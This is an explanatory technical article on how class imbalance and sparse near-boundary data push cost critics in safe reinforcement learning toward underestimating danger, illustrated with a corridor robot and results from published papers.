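# Class imbalance and sparse boundary data in training cost critics for safe reinforcement learning

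## What is a cost critic, and when does it miss a danger?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At every time step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training changes the policy to increase the sum of rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds the constraint that the agent should avoid violations, which are events such as a collision or a fall. Many methods rely on a cost critic, a learned function that estimates the future safety cost, or the probability of a violation, after the agent takes an action in a state. It is also called a safety critic or safety Q-function.

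For example, a wheeled robot might drive down a corridor to a shelf just in front of a wall. Its state is its distance to the wall and its speed. Its action is how hard it accelerates or brakes. The reward is higher the sooner it arrives, so driving fast and braking late increases the reward. The cost is 1 in any step where the robot touches the wall and 0 otherwise.

### The constrained problem

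The formal name for this setting is a constrained Markov decision process: a control problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and in which a cost runs alongside the reward. In the form given by Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, and leaving out a term that keeps the policy close to its training data, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

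$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)\Big] \le \kappa .$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ the cost and $\kappa$ the cost limit. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later events count for less. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) ends the episode at the first violation. The cost can then be 1 at most once, so the expected cost becomes a discounted probability of hitting the wall.

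This constraint limits the average cost over runs. Suppose the robot starts fast and close to the wall in one run out of twenty, and crashes in all of those runs and no others. Ignoring the discount, its policy meets a limit of 0.05, even though it crashes every time from some starting states. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses a similar braking task to argue that a constraint on expected cost poorly describes which individual states are safe.

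One could also drop the constraint and give a crash a large negative reward. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011; first published in a journal in 2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that the designer then doesn't know the probability of a crash and cannot cap it. They also consider it inappropriate to combine a chemical plant's yield and the harm from an explosion there in a single measure. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, offer a partial answer. They work out how large the penalty must be for every unsafe action to rank below every safe one, provided that an unavoidable violation occurs within a known number of steps. But their result holds for exact values, which a learned value function does not provide.

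### The constraint boundary

A collision can become unavoidable before a robot touches anything. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analyses a vehicle that approaches a fixed obstacle and can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, so it needs $v^2/20$ metres to stop from speed $v$. With the same brakes, the robot in the corridor needs 0.8 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. If it brakes fully when it is 1 metre from the wall, it stops with 20 centimetres to spare. At 0.6 metres it is too late, and even under full braking the robot hits the wall 0.2 seconds later at 2 metres per second.

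During those 0.2 seconds the cost is zero. No sensor reports a violation, because none has happened yet. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable: it is not itself a violation, but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) divides the state space accordingly into violating states, irrecoverable states and states from which some controller can stay safe forever. The engineer writes down only the set of violations. The other two sets follow from the physics of the system, which the engineer may not know. (Other papers call the safe states viable, as *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) does, or feasible.)

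The constraint boundary is the line between states where a violation can still be avoided and states where it cannot. For the robot, this is the curve where distance equals $v^2/20$, not the wall itself.

An action is safe or unsafe depending on which side of this line it leaves the robot. At 1 metre and 4 metres per second, coasting for a tenth of a second puts the robot at 0.6 metres with its speed unchanged, which is irrecoverable. Braking fully for the same time puts it at 0.65 metres and 3 metres per second, where it needs 0.45 metres to stop. The same state therefore offers a safe action and an unsafe one, and neither has an immediate cost, so a cost critic has to take the action as an input as well as the state, and look further ahead than the next step. Yang and colleagues show that a controller that checked the constraint only a few steps ahead crashed from some starting states where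 timely braking would have worked. With a look-ahead of ten steps, or one second, it could keep the vehicle safe starting from nearly every state where that was possible.

Saying that a crash can still be avoided assumes the best possible driving, which a policy in training does not achieve. In Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the set of states that the policy could keep safe was small after 10 iterations and came close to the theoretical maximum only after 10,000. The current policy can therefore crash from a state that the best policy could recover from. A critic that estimates what the current policy will do may disagree about such a state with one that estimates what the best policy could do, and both can be correct.

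### Two kinds of critic

The critic that estimates a probability took its present deep-learning form in Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, who named their method SQRL, for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning. The idea is older. Geibel and Wysotzki had already defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, and had shown that it is an ordinary value function for a cost that equals 1 once if an error occurs and 0 otherwise. Their definition of risk has no discount, and SQRL adds one. Let $I(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a violation and 0 if not. The critic should satisfy

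$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. Training draws recorded transitions from a replay buffer, the store of past experience, and reduces the squared error

$$\Big(Q(s,a) - \big[I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a')\big]\Big)^2 ,$$

in which $\bar{Q}$ is a delayed copy of the critic itself. If the robot is touching the wall, the target is 1. If it is not, the target is the critic's own estimate for the next step, slightly reduced, so that a certain crash $k$ steps away scores $\gamma^k$ rather than 1. Training an estimate on another estimate in this way is called bootstrapping. The policy in the equation is the one that the critic itself restricts, because Srinivasan and colleagues expected data from early, reckless policies to make the critic too cautious.

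The other kind of critic estimates how bad the worst future moment will be. It comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that computes which states a system can keep out of trouble. It needs a signal $\ell(s)$ that is positive in a violation and negative or zero elsewhere. For the robot, minus the distance to the wall will do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, define the value of a state under a fixed policy as the largest $\ell$ that will ever occur from there on, which gives

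$$V(s) = \max\{\ell(s),\, V(s')\} .$$

If the value is zero or below, the policy never violates the constraint from that state, and the magnitude is the margin. Under full braking, the robot at 1 metre and 4 metres per second has a value of −0.2 because it stops 20 centimetres short of the wall. At 0.6 metres and the same speed, the value is +0.2 because the robot needs 20 centimetres more than it has to stop.

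As a training rule this equation has a defect. A critic that returned 100 for every state would satisfy it perfectly, as long as $\ell$ never exceeds 100. In technical terms the update is not a contraction: repeating it does not pull different starting guesses towards one answer. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Chen and colleagues both credit the usual repair to Fisac and colleagues, who in 2019 mixed in a little of the present signal:

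$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \max\{\ell(s),\, V(s')\} .$$

This version has a single solution, which approaches the true worst case as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Keswani and colleagues train a critic over states and actions on the same target, but for the best available policy instead of a fixed one. Their $V(s')$ approximates the lowest hazard among the actions that the data contain for that state. A state counts as feasible if its value is zero or below, and infeasible otherwise. Some papers, such as *CrossSafe* (2026), flip the sign, so negative values mean failure and the minimum and maximum are swapped.

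When violations are rare, the choice of signal matters more than the sign. Yang and colleagues point out that reachability values can use a continuous measurement such as distance, while critics of accumulated cost typically get a yes-or-no signal. A robot that records its distance to a wall learns something about the wall from every run, even when it stops in time, whereas a robot with a yes-or-no signal learns where the wall is only by hitting it. Using reachability does not guarantee this advantage. Keswani and colleagues compute their signal from the recorded cost, assigning −1 to a step without cost and 25 to a step with cost, which discards the distance.

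### Filter and penalty

A critic can act as a filter on a finished policy. SQRL samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and executes one of the rest. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. In a simulated task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, Srinivasan and colleagues found that the agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits at 0.2. Luo and colleagues instead have a separate recovery policy take over whenever the estimate crosses the threshold.

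When a filter misses a danger, the robot carries out the dangerous action. If the critic rates coasting at 1 metre as harmless, the robot coasts, and one step later no action can help. A recovery policy may not catch the error either, because it takes control only when the critic's estimate signals danger. It also learns by minimising the same critic's estimates, so it can miss the same dangers. Choosing by reward may make things worse. Keswani and colleagues generate 16 candidate actions, keep those that the critic rates as feasible, and execute the one with the highest estimated reward. In the corridor, late braking earns more reward, so a dangerous action that the critic wrongly rates as feasible is likely to be the one chosen. SQRL has a proof that filtered policies stay below the risk threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic's estimates are correct.

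The critic can also enter the training of the policy as a penalty. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, SQRL adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \nu\,\big(\epsilon - Q(s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated risk and $\nu$ a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, that rises while estimated risk is above $\epsilon$ and falls while it is below. Say $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the true risk of coasting is 0.9. A correct critic subtracts $0.8\nu$ from the objective. A critic that estimates 0.02 adds $0.08\nu$, so training now pays the policy a small bonus for coasting. The low estimate also pushes $\nu$ down, and $\nu$ is shared, so the penalty weakens in every other state too. A miss in the filter is one bad action at one moment. A miss in the penalty becomes a habit, which stays in the policy until further training removes it.

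Keswani and colleagues avoid the shared weight by sorting the training examples. The policy learns to increase reward on examples that the critic rates as feasible, and to reduce hazard on those it rates as infeasible. If the critic misses a danger, it rates an infeasible example as feasible, and the policy learns to seek reward there when it should have learned to reduce hazard.

### Counting the errors

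Every decision of a critic falls into one of four cells, which together form the confusion matrix. With "unsafe" as the positive class they are:

| | Critic rates it unsafe | Critic rates it safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Actually unsafe** | true positive | false negative (missed danger) |
| **Actually safe** | false positive (false alarm) | true negative |

The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe cases that the critic misses. Recall is the share it catches, or 1 minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified. The dividing line between "safe" and "unsafe" is normally zero for a worst-case critic and the filter threshold for a probability critic. The same probability critic therefore has a different false-negative rate at a threshold of 0.05 than at 0.2.

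Suppose we take 10,000 state–action pairs from the robot's records, and 100 of them are unsafe. One critic labels every pair safe. Another flags 80 of the 100 unsafe pairs and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones.

| | Always "safe" | Imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught | 0 | 80 |
| Dangers missed | 100 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 297 |
| Safe pairs passed | 9,900 | 9,603 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 96.8% |
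| False-negative rate | 100% | 20% |
| Precision | undefined | 21% |

The useless critic has the higher accuracy. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also warns that when most records are harmless, correct negatives can keep accuracy high while the predictor misses much of the risk. That paper deals with software agents and likewise treats risk as the positive class.

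Much of the robotics literature instead treats "safe" as the positive class, which swaps the names of the errors. Keswani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the share of unsafe cases that the critic rated as safe, which is the false-negative rate in the table above. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses "false negative rate" for the rate of false alarms, and defends a higher rate as a tradeoff for caution. Precision also changes meaning. Keswani and colleagues define it as the share of "feasible" ratings that are not followed by a violation, and by that measure the critic that returns "safe" for all 10,000 pairs has a precision of 99%.

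## How rare are violations and near-boundary cases in the training data?

The 1% share of unsafe cases in the example above was invented. Real training data can contain far more or far less, depending mostly on how people collected the data and whether an episode continues after a violation.

### Data collected by crashing on purpose

The most detailed counts are old. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a critic and a recovery policy before the agent started on its task, using transitions (single recorded steps) that they had collected for the purpose. In the navigation tasks they placed the agent at random points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. In Object Extraction, a simulated gripper has to lift a red block without toppling any blocks. There they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to the controls once it was close,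 which made toppling likely. Violations were still a minority in every task:

| Task | Transitions | Violating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Physical robot arm | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze seen through images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |

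An agent heading for a wall spends most of its steps approaching it. The counts also leave out irrecoverable states, because these have no cost yet. If the robot in the corridor coasts towards the wall at 4 metres per second and records its state every tenth of a second, it records about two irrecoverable states before the collision.

Thananjeyan and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time on Object Extraction. The system did much worse without pretraining. Its performance dropped much less when they kept the pretraining but stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy during the task. Performance also held up when they reduced the pretraining data to 1,000 transitions, but dropped significantly with fewer. If those 1,000 had the same proportion of violations as the full set, they contained only about 18.

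That is surprisingly few, but the result comes from one simulated task, and the experiment measured the whole system's performance, not how many dangers the critic missed. The experiment also removed harmless and violating transitions together, so a shortage of either could have caused the drop below 1,000.

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) normally start training with no examples of violations, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic has anything to learn from. In one test, on a simulated car that must avoid traps, they put 1,000 labelled transitions into the replay buffer before training. Failures fell for every method they compared, and fell most for their own, which deliberately overestimates risk.

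The labels in this test marked a state as unsafe if the car was inside a trap, but the car fails only after 25 steps in traps. Many of the "unsafe" examples could come from well before a failure, and a critic may learn more from these than from the same number of failures. The test used only one seeding size, so it shows that labelled examples help but not how many a critic needs.

The number of violations can also overstate how much a critic can learn from them, because repeated, similar failures add little information about other situations. For *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected two million transitions for pretraining. They used random actions to generate half of them because the failures in a standard learning algorithm's replay buffer resembled each other.

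### Benchmarks where most runs contain a violation

Many current methods learn only from a fixed data set, where violations can outnumber safe examples. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) documents DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a common benchmark whose trajectories (complete recorded runs) cover a wide range of trade-offs between reward and cost.

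Keswani and colleagues found it infeasible to train only on trajectories without any cost. Such trajectories made up less than 3% of the data in the three tasks they examined, in which simulated robots earn reward for running forward and incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) plots four representative DSRL data sets and reports that unsafe trajectories, meaning those whose total cost exceeds a threshold, often outnumber safe ones.

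These figures count trajectories, but a critic trains on single steps. Keswani and colleagues then kept the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. In AntVelocity, one of the three tasks, those trajectories had an average cost of 10.46. If each violating step has a cost of 1 and each trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, as their evaluation runs did, about 1% of the steps in this subset are violations. The share in the full data must be higher. But even if nearly every trajectory breaks the speed limit at some point, a sizeable part of the data can consist almost entirely of safe steps.

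DSRL runs can collect this many violations because they continue after the first one. In *Recovery RL* the first violation ends the episode.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between policies. In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) use a cost that is rare by design. It combines a small penalty for large actions with a spike whenever the magnitude of the agent's observation exceeds 15. They describe this threshold as a stress test, not a physical boundary. In 300 episodes (223,607 transitions) from 15 policies, only seven policies had both transitions that hit the threshold and transitions that did not. A critic trained on data from any one of the other eight would have seen only one class.

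Collisions are rare in normal traffic, so *ScenePilot* (2026) trains a second policy to create hazardous encounters. It learns over 400,000 steps in eight simulated scenarios. Even with this policy, the training method had to correct for a severe imbalance between risky and non-risky frames.

### How the imbalance grows during training

When an agent collects its own data, the mix changes as it learns. At the start there may be too many violations. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) notes that a driving agent's early actions are largely random, so it collides often, and that training on this experience can produce an overly cautious policy. Later the policy improves and the collisions stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* describes what follows: the data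 drift towards safe samples, and the critic can forget kinds of failure that it had already learned. (Its method therefore keeps unsafe transitions in a buffer of their own.)

Suppose 5% of the corridor robot's first 10,000 transitions are violations, and 0.01% of all later ones. After a million transitions, the replay buffer contains 500 early violations and 99 later ones, which together make up 0.06% of the data. If the buffer is now full and drops its oldest entries first, the next 10,000 transitions replace all 500 early violations, leaving about 100 violations in a million transitions.

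Training draws small random batches from this buffer. At a violation rate of 0.01%, a batch of 256 transitions contains 0.0256 violations on average, or about one every 39 batches. At Object Extraction's violation rate of 1.8%, a batch of the same size would contain four or five.

A violation rate of 0.01% is plausible. In one comparison, Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the limit at a failure probability of 0.05 per episode, with episodes of 500 steps. A policy exactly at that limit fails once in 20 episodes, or about once in 10,000 transitions. The rate is this low partly because episodes end at the first violation, so a 500-step episode that ends in a crash adds one violation and 499 transitions with zero cost.

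An effective filter makes violations even rarer and removes evidence about the actions it blocks. Thananjeyan and colleagues update their critic on the actions the agent executed, so when the recovery policy steps in, the data don't show what the original action would have done. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the buffer contains only the actions of a policy trained for safety. If a robot has to handle a bag, that policy may never grasp it, so the critic is rarely trained on the outcome of dragging the bag along the table, even though the filter will have to evaluate such actions.

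Missing evidence makes false alarms harder to correct than missed dangers. Zhang and colleagues compare the agent to a learner driver who has gone off the road several times on narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, and avoids them from then on. Because the driver never tries them again, this false alarm is never corrected. A missed danger can be corrected because the agent carries out the action and adds the violation to the buffer, but this happens only after a crash. The new violation may also take a while to have any effect if it is one transition among a million.

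### Near misses are scarce for a different reason

Near-boundary cases would be uncommon even if violations were plentiful, because they occupy only a thin strip of the state space on either side of the constraint boundary. Cautious policies avoid this strip and reckless ones cross it quickly, so both collect little data there.

For the corridor robot, we count a state as near the boundary if the distance to the wall is within 10 centimetres of the stopping distance. At 4 metres per second, these states form a strip from 0.7 to 0.9 metres from the wall. A coasting robot moves 40 centimetres between records, twice the width of the strip, so only about half of runs have a record in it. Ten thousand crashes would therefore produce ten thousand violations and about five thousand near-boundary records. A careful robot that always stays at least 30 centimetres beyond its stopping distance would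 produce neither.

Hard braking at the last moment does fill the strip. If the robot brakes fully from 0.85 metres, its distance to the wall and its stopping distance shrink together, so it stays 5 centimetres clear of the boundary until it stops and leaves four or five records. Near-boundary data therefore tend to come from policies that brake both late and precisely. A policy that pursues reward right up to its limit may behave like this, and the best runs in the DSRL speed tasks probably stay just below the limit. But most policies in training are not that precise. *Real-DRL* (2025), a paper on learning in physical systems, calls such cases marginal samples. It notes that they matter for safety but that agents seldom visit them, and that random sampling from the buffer cannot guarantee enough of them.

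A data set can have many violations and few near misses, or the reverse. A robot that drives into obstacles produces the first kind, and one that brakes late but stops before the wall produces the second. If the cost signal is binary, the late-braking robot's recorded costs are all zero, just like those of a robot that never came near the wall. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) shows the effect on a critic in a highway simulator. When the critic received a cost only at the final unsafe state, it predicted almost no cost elsewhere, even for states already dangerously close to other vehicles.

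The two shortages also lead to different errors. Without violations, a critic with a yes-or-no signal has no evidence that the wall is dangerous. With violations but no near misses, it can learn that the wall is dangerous but not exactly where the boundary is. Suppose the records at 4 metres per second show crashes from 0.5 metres or less and safe stops from 1.2 metres or more. Any boundary between those distances fits the data, but the true one is at 0.8 metres. A critic that places it at 0.6 metres rates some states as safe even though a crash is certain, while one that places it at 1.1 metres raises false alarms.

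Keswani and colleagues likewise warn that poor coverage near the boundary can lead to violations or excessive caution. Their own test showed only excessive caution. After retraining on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, their policies had zero cost in all three speed tasks, but normalised reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 in AntVelocity and from 0.83 to 0.27 in Hopper. It barely changed in HalfCheetah.

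This may not be a very good test of limited boundary coverage, although they present it as one. Sorting by total cost removes runs with many steps above the speed limit but not steps just below it, so the remaining runs could still contain many near misses. The data set also shrank to a fifth of its size, which can raise the cost by itself. When they kept a quarter of the trajectories in DroneCircle, a drone task, the cost rose from zero to about half the permitted limit. A cleaner test would reduce only the number of states next to the boundary, while keeping the number of violations and the size of the data set fixed.

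## Why does rarity push a cost critic toward predicting safety?

Rarity alone does not make a critic wrong. Suppose an action in some state leads to a violation with probability $p$, and the critic outputs a number $q$ for it. Over many recorded outcomes, the average squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $q = p$, whether $p$ is 0.5 or 0.0001. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, costs $-\log q$ when the violation happens and $-\log(1-q)$ when it does not, and its average is also smallest at $q = p$. If the state itself is rare in the data, the whole expression gets a small weight in the total loss, but the minimum stays where it is. With unlimited data, and a network flexible enough to give every state its own value, the critic would learn the true probability despite any imbalance.

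Mean absolute error, by contrast, is smallest when the critic predicts the median outcome, which is "no violation" whenever $p$ is below one half. A critic trained with absolute error would therefore predict zero for a risk of 40%, even with unlimited data.

Most critics use squared error or cross-entropy, so their trouble comes from elsewhere. Their data are limited, they share weights between states, and they steer a policy that responds to their errors. (Bootstrapping adds errors of its own.)

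### Regions without a recorded failure

Suppose an action fails in 0.1% of visits, and the data contain 500 visits. The probability that the action never fails in those visits is $0.999^{500}$, or about 0.61. The best-fitting estimate of the failure rate is therefore zero in most such data sets.

The estimate is correct on average. About 30% of the data sets contain exactly one failure and give an estimated risk of 0.2%, twice the true value, and another 9% contain more than one. But a designer has only one data set, and it probably contains no failure. The designer would need about 3,000 visits to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

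A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would allow this action even if the risk estimate were exact, but a robot that takes the action 1,000 times a day will crash about once a day. Much larger risks can also go unrecorded if visits are few. At a risk of 20%, the probability of seeing no failures in three visits is 0.51.

Hou and colleagues note that when events are rare, the data provide little evidence about the cost of some state–action pairs. They train several critics on different random samples of the data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This helps if some critics were trained on a failure and others were not. If the data contain no failures, the critics may all predict zero cost.

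### The rare-events bias

Political scientists had a related problem in predicting wars. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) describe a data set of 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries. The two countries were at war in only 1,042 of these records, or 0.34%. The standard tool for such data is logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an event, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. King and Zeng argue that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events.

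Their intuition also applies to the robot in the corridor. At 4 metres per second, every distance below 0.8 metres is unsafe. Suppose the data contain plenty of safe records up to that boundary but only five unsafe ones, spread uniformly at random between 0 and 0.8 metres. On average, the unsafe record farthest from the wall is at 0.67 metres. A dividing line halfway between the two groups falls at about 0.73 metres, so the critic rates a 7-centimetre strip as safe even though a crash there is certain. With 100 unsafe records, the farthest is at 0.79 metres on average, and the error almost disappears. The critic errs toward predicting safety because a small sample rarely includes points close to the edge of its region, and only the unsafe sample is small here.

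For a model with a single input whose weight is already known, King and Zeng derive a rough formula for the bias in the constant:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi\,(1-\bar\pi)} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\bar\pi$ the average probability of the event. The bias is negative when $\bar\pi$ is below one half. Since $n\bar\pi$ is the expected number of events, the bias for rare events is close to −1 divided by twice that number. Five events lower the estimated odds by about 10%, 18 events by about 3%, and the 363 violations in the Object Extraction data by about 0.1%.

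So the number of events matters here, not their share. Allison (2012) likewise explains in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that 20 events in a sample of 1,000 are a problem, but 2,000 in a sample of 100,000 are not, although both are 2%.

King and Zeng identify a second source of underestimation. People usually compute a probability from the single best-fitting model and ignore how uncertain that model is. Suppose the data are equally compatible with risks of 0.2%, 1% and 4.7%, which are evenly spaced in log-odds. The middle model gives 1%, but the average of the three is 2%. Averaging over the plausible models raises the estimate whenever the event is improbable, and in King and Zeng's simulations it also reduced the estimates' squared error.

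This evidence about critics is weaker than it may seem. The fitted probabilities in a logistic regression still average to the observed event rate, as King and Zeng point out, so an underestimate in one part of the data comes with an overestimate in another. Their most striking figures also compare ordinary estimates with their own corrected ones rather than with the true probabilities. In samples of 20,000 with 0.15% events, the two sets of estimates differed by up to 1.8 percentage points. They expect larger effects in models with many parameters, such as neural networks, but they tested only logistic regression.

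### Safe neighbours

When training changes a network's estimate for one state, its estimates for similar states change too, because the network does not store a separate value for each state.

Suppose the corridor floor has a patch of oil. The data contain 10 records from the oil, where late braking has a true risk of 0.5, and 90 from the dry floor, where the risk is zero. If the network cannot distinguish the two surfaces, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average risk over all 100 records, 0.05. That is ten times too low on the oil and slightly too high on the dry floor.

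Ten times as much data in the same proportions would still give an estimate of 0.05. With equal numbers of records from oil and dry floor, the estimate would be 0.25. This error therefore depends on the share of unsafe examples, unlike the bias in logistic regression, which depends on their number. It disappears only if the network has enough records from each surface and can tell the two apart, for instance from an input that reveals the oil.

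The same averaging can also make a critic too cautious. On a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the safe region is small, and the high risk of neighbouring states raises the critic's risk estimate for the bridge. Averaging pulls estimates toward whichever class is more common nearby, which is usually the safe class when violations are rare.

### Small errors at the threshold

A filter allows or blocks each action by comparing its estimated risk with a threshold, which is 0.1 by default in SQRL. Training reduces the size of the critic's errors, not the number that cross this threshold. If an action has a true risk of 0.15 and the critic estimates 0.08, the error of 0.07 adds only 0.0049 to the squared loss, but the filter allows a dangerous action. If the true risk is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.5, the error is almost six times as large, but the filter still blocks the action.

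Discounting can leave very little room for error. Srinivasan and colleagues use a default safety discount of 0.7, so a certain crash six steps away has a value of $0.7^6$, or about 0.118. Underestimating that value by 16% is enough to put it below the threshold. At seven steps the correct value is about 0.08, which is already below the threshold, so even a perfect critic would not flag the crash. Whether this matters depends on how many steps the robot needs to avoid the crash.

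Late alarms do occur in practice. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses one policy to pursue goals and another to restore safety, and switches between them at set thresholds. In a task where a moving cart has to balance a pole, every mistake under one pair of thresholds happened while the safety policy was in control. The paper attributes this to switching too late, but its analysis also suggests that the safety policy had little training in those situations. A better-trained policy might have rescued the pole from the same position, so these failures are not clear evidence of underestimated risk.

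### Forgetting old failures

Failures make up a shrinking share of the replay buffer as the policy improves. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, built a toy game to show the effect this can have. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per step, plus random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is higher further to the right, but a player who goes beyond 1 falls off and the episode ends.

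A simple policy solves the task by moving right up to a certain position and left beyond it. Lipton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm in which a neural network estimates the long-term reward of each action. It quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it began moving right from every position. In the classic cart-and-pole task, which also has a perfect solution, the same algorithm eventually kept failing at a constant rate.

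Lipton and colleagues explain that an agent that avoids the edge stops collecting data there. Updates for other positions keep changing the shared weights, and few or no examples from the edge correct the estimates there. Eventually the agent drifts back to the edge and falls, which supplies new failures. They argue that a larger buffer only delays this. Even if the agent keeps all its experience and samples from it evenly, the share of failures in the training data shrinks toward zero.

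The network in these experiments estimated reward, not cost, and Lipton and colleagues counted falls instead of checking the network's predictions near the edge. Sampling catastrophic states more often did not improve on the standard algorithm, which suggests that a shortage of failures in the training batches was not the only problem. Adding a separate model that learned to recognise the states shortly before a failure did help. In the hill game, every agent with this model stopped falling within 14 runs. The states leading up to a fall may therefore matter as much as the fall itself.

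A cost critic probably has the same weakness, and its estimates are likely to drift downward. When almost all the remaining examples have zero cost, updates on them will tend to lower the estimates for similar states too.

### The policy finds the errors

Even a critic that is right on average can underestimate the risk of the actions that a policy chooses. Suppose a filter checks 16 actions, each with a true risk of 0.15, against a threshold of 0.1. The critic's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each action then has a 16% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 94%. The filter executes one of the actions that pass, so it nearly always executes a dangerous action and records its risk as below 0.1.

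Similar actions tend to share the same error, which makes the true figure lower. But training a policy is a much longer search than picking from 16 candidates. Each update moves the policy towards actions with high reward and low estimated cost, and dangerous actions whose cost is underestimated often have both. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated cost values as a key factor in violations during training. Minimising over noisy estimates can also lower the critic's training targets.

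An agent that learns from a fixed data set never experiences a crash that would correct the critic's error, so its policy can keep exploiting that error.

In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) report the kind of gap that selection would produce. They train teams of agents inside a learned simulator that predicts the next state and its cost. In one task, two groups of eight soldiers fight in the video game StarCraft, and the cost mostly counts lost soldiers. On recorded data, the average error of the cost predictions was below 1% of the real cost. But when the simulator played out the policy's next 14 steps, it predicted a cost about a third too low. Across two tasks and several settings, the predicted cost was too low in 17 of 18 runs.

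Selection is probably not the whole explanation. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the gap is the sum of two errors, one in the predicted cost of each step and one in the simulator's prediction of where the team will go next. In the StarCraft task, the second error also made predicted future costs too low for an agent they had trained to ignore cost. Training did not reward that agent for low cost estimates, although an agent trained only to win may still favour simulated battles in which its soldiers survive.

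### A penalty with nothing to act on

Many methods respond to violations by raising the weight on cost until the policy behaves. Shmueli and Shperberg give a small example in which this fails completely. An agent chooses once between two actions, the cost limit is zero, and the training data happen to contain no example of the unsafe action's cost:

| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost | Reward minus β × predicted cost |
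|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The policy maximises the last column, so it picks the unsafe action. The measured real cost is above the limit, so the method raises the weight $\beta$. But $\beta$ multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so raising it doesn't change the last column. The policy keeps picking the unsafe action, and $\beta$ grows without limit.

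If the predicted cost of the unsafe action were 0.01 instead of 0, the safe action would score higher as soon as $\beta$ passed 100. A rising weight can make up for an estimate that is a hundred times too low, provided that the critic still ranks the two actions correctly. If the critic predicts the same cost for both, raising the weight does not change which action scores higher. In SQRL, the weight would not rise in this case because it follows the estimated risk.

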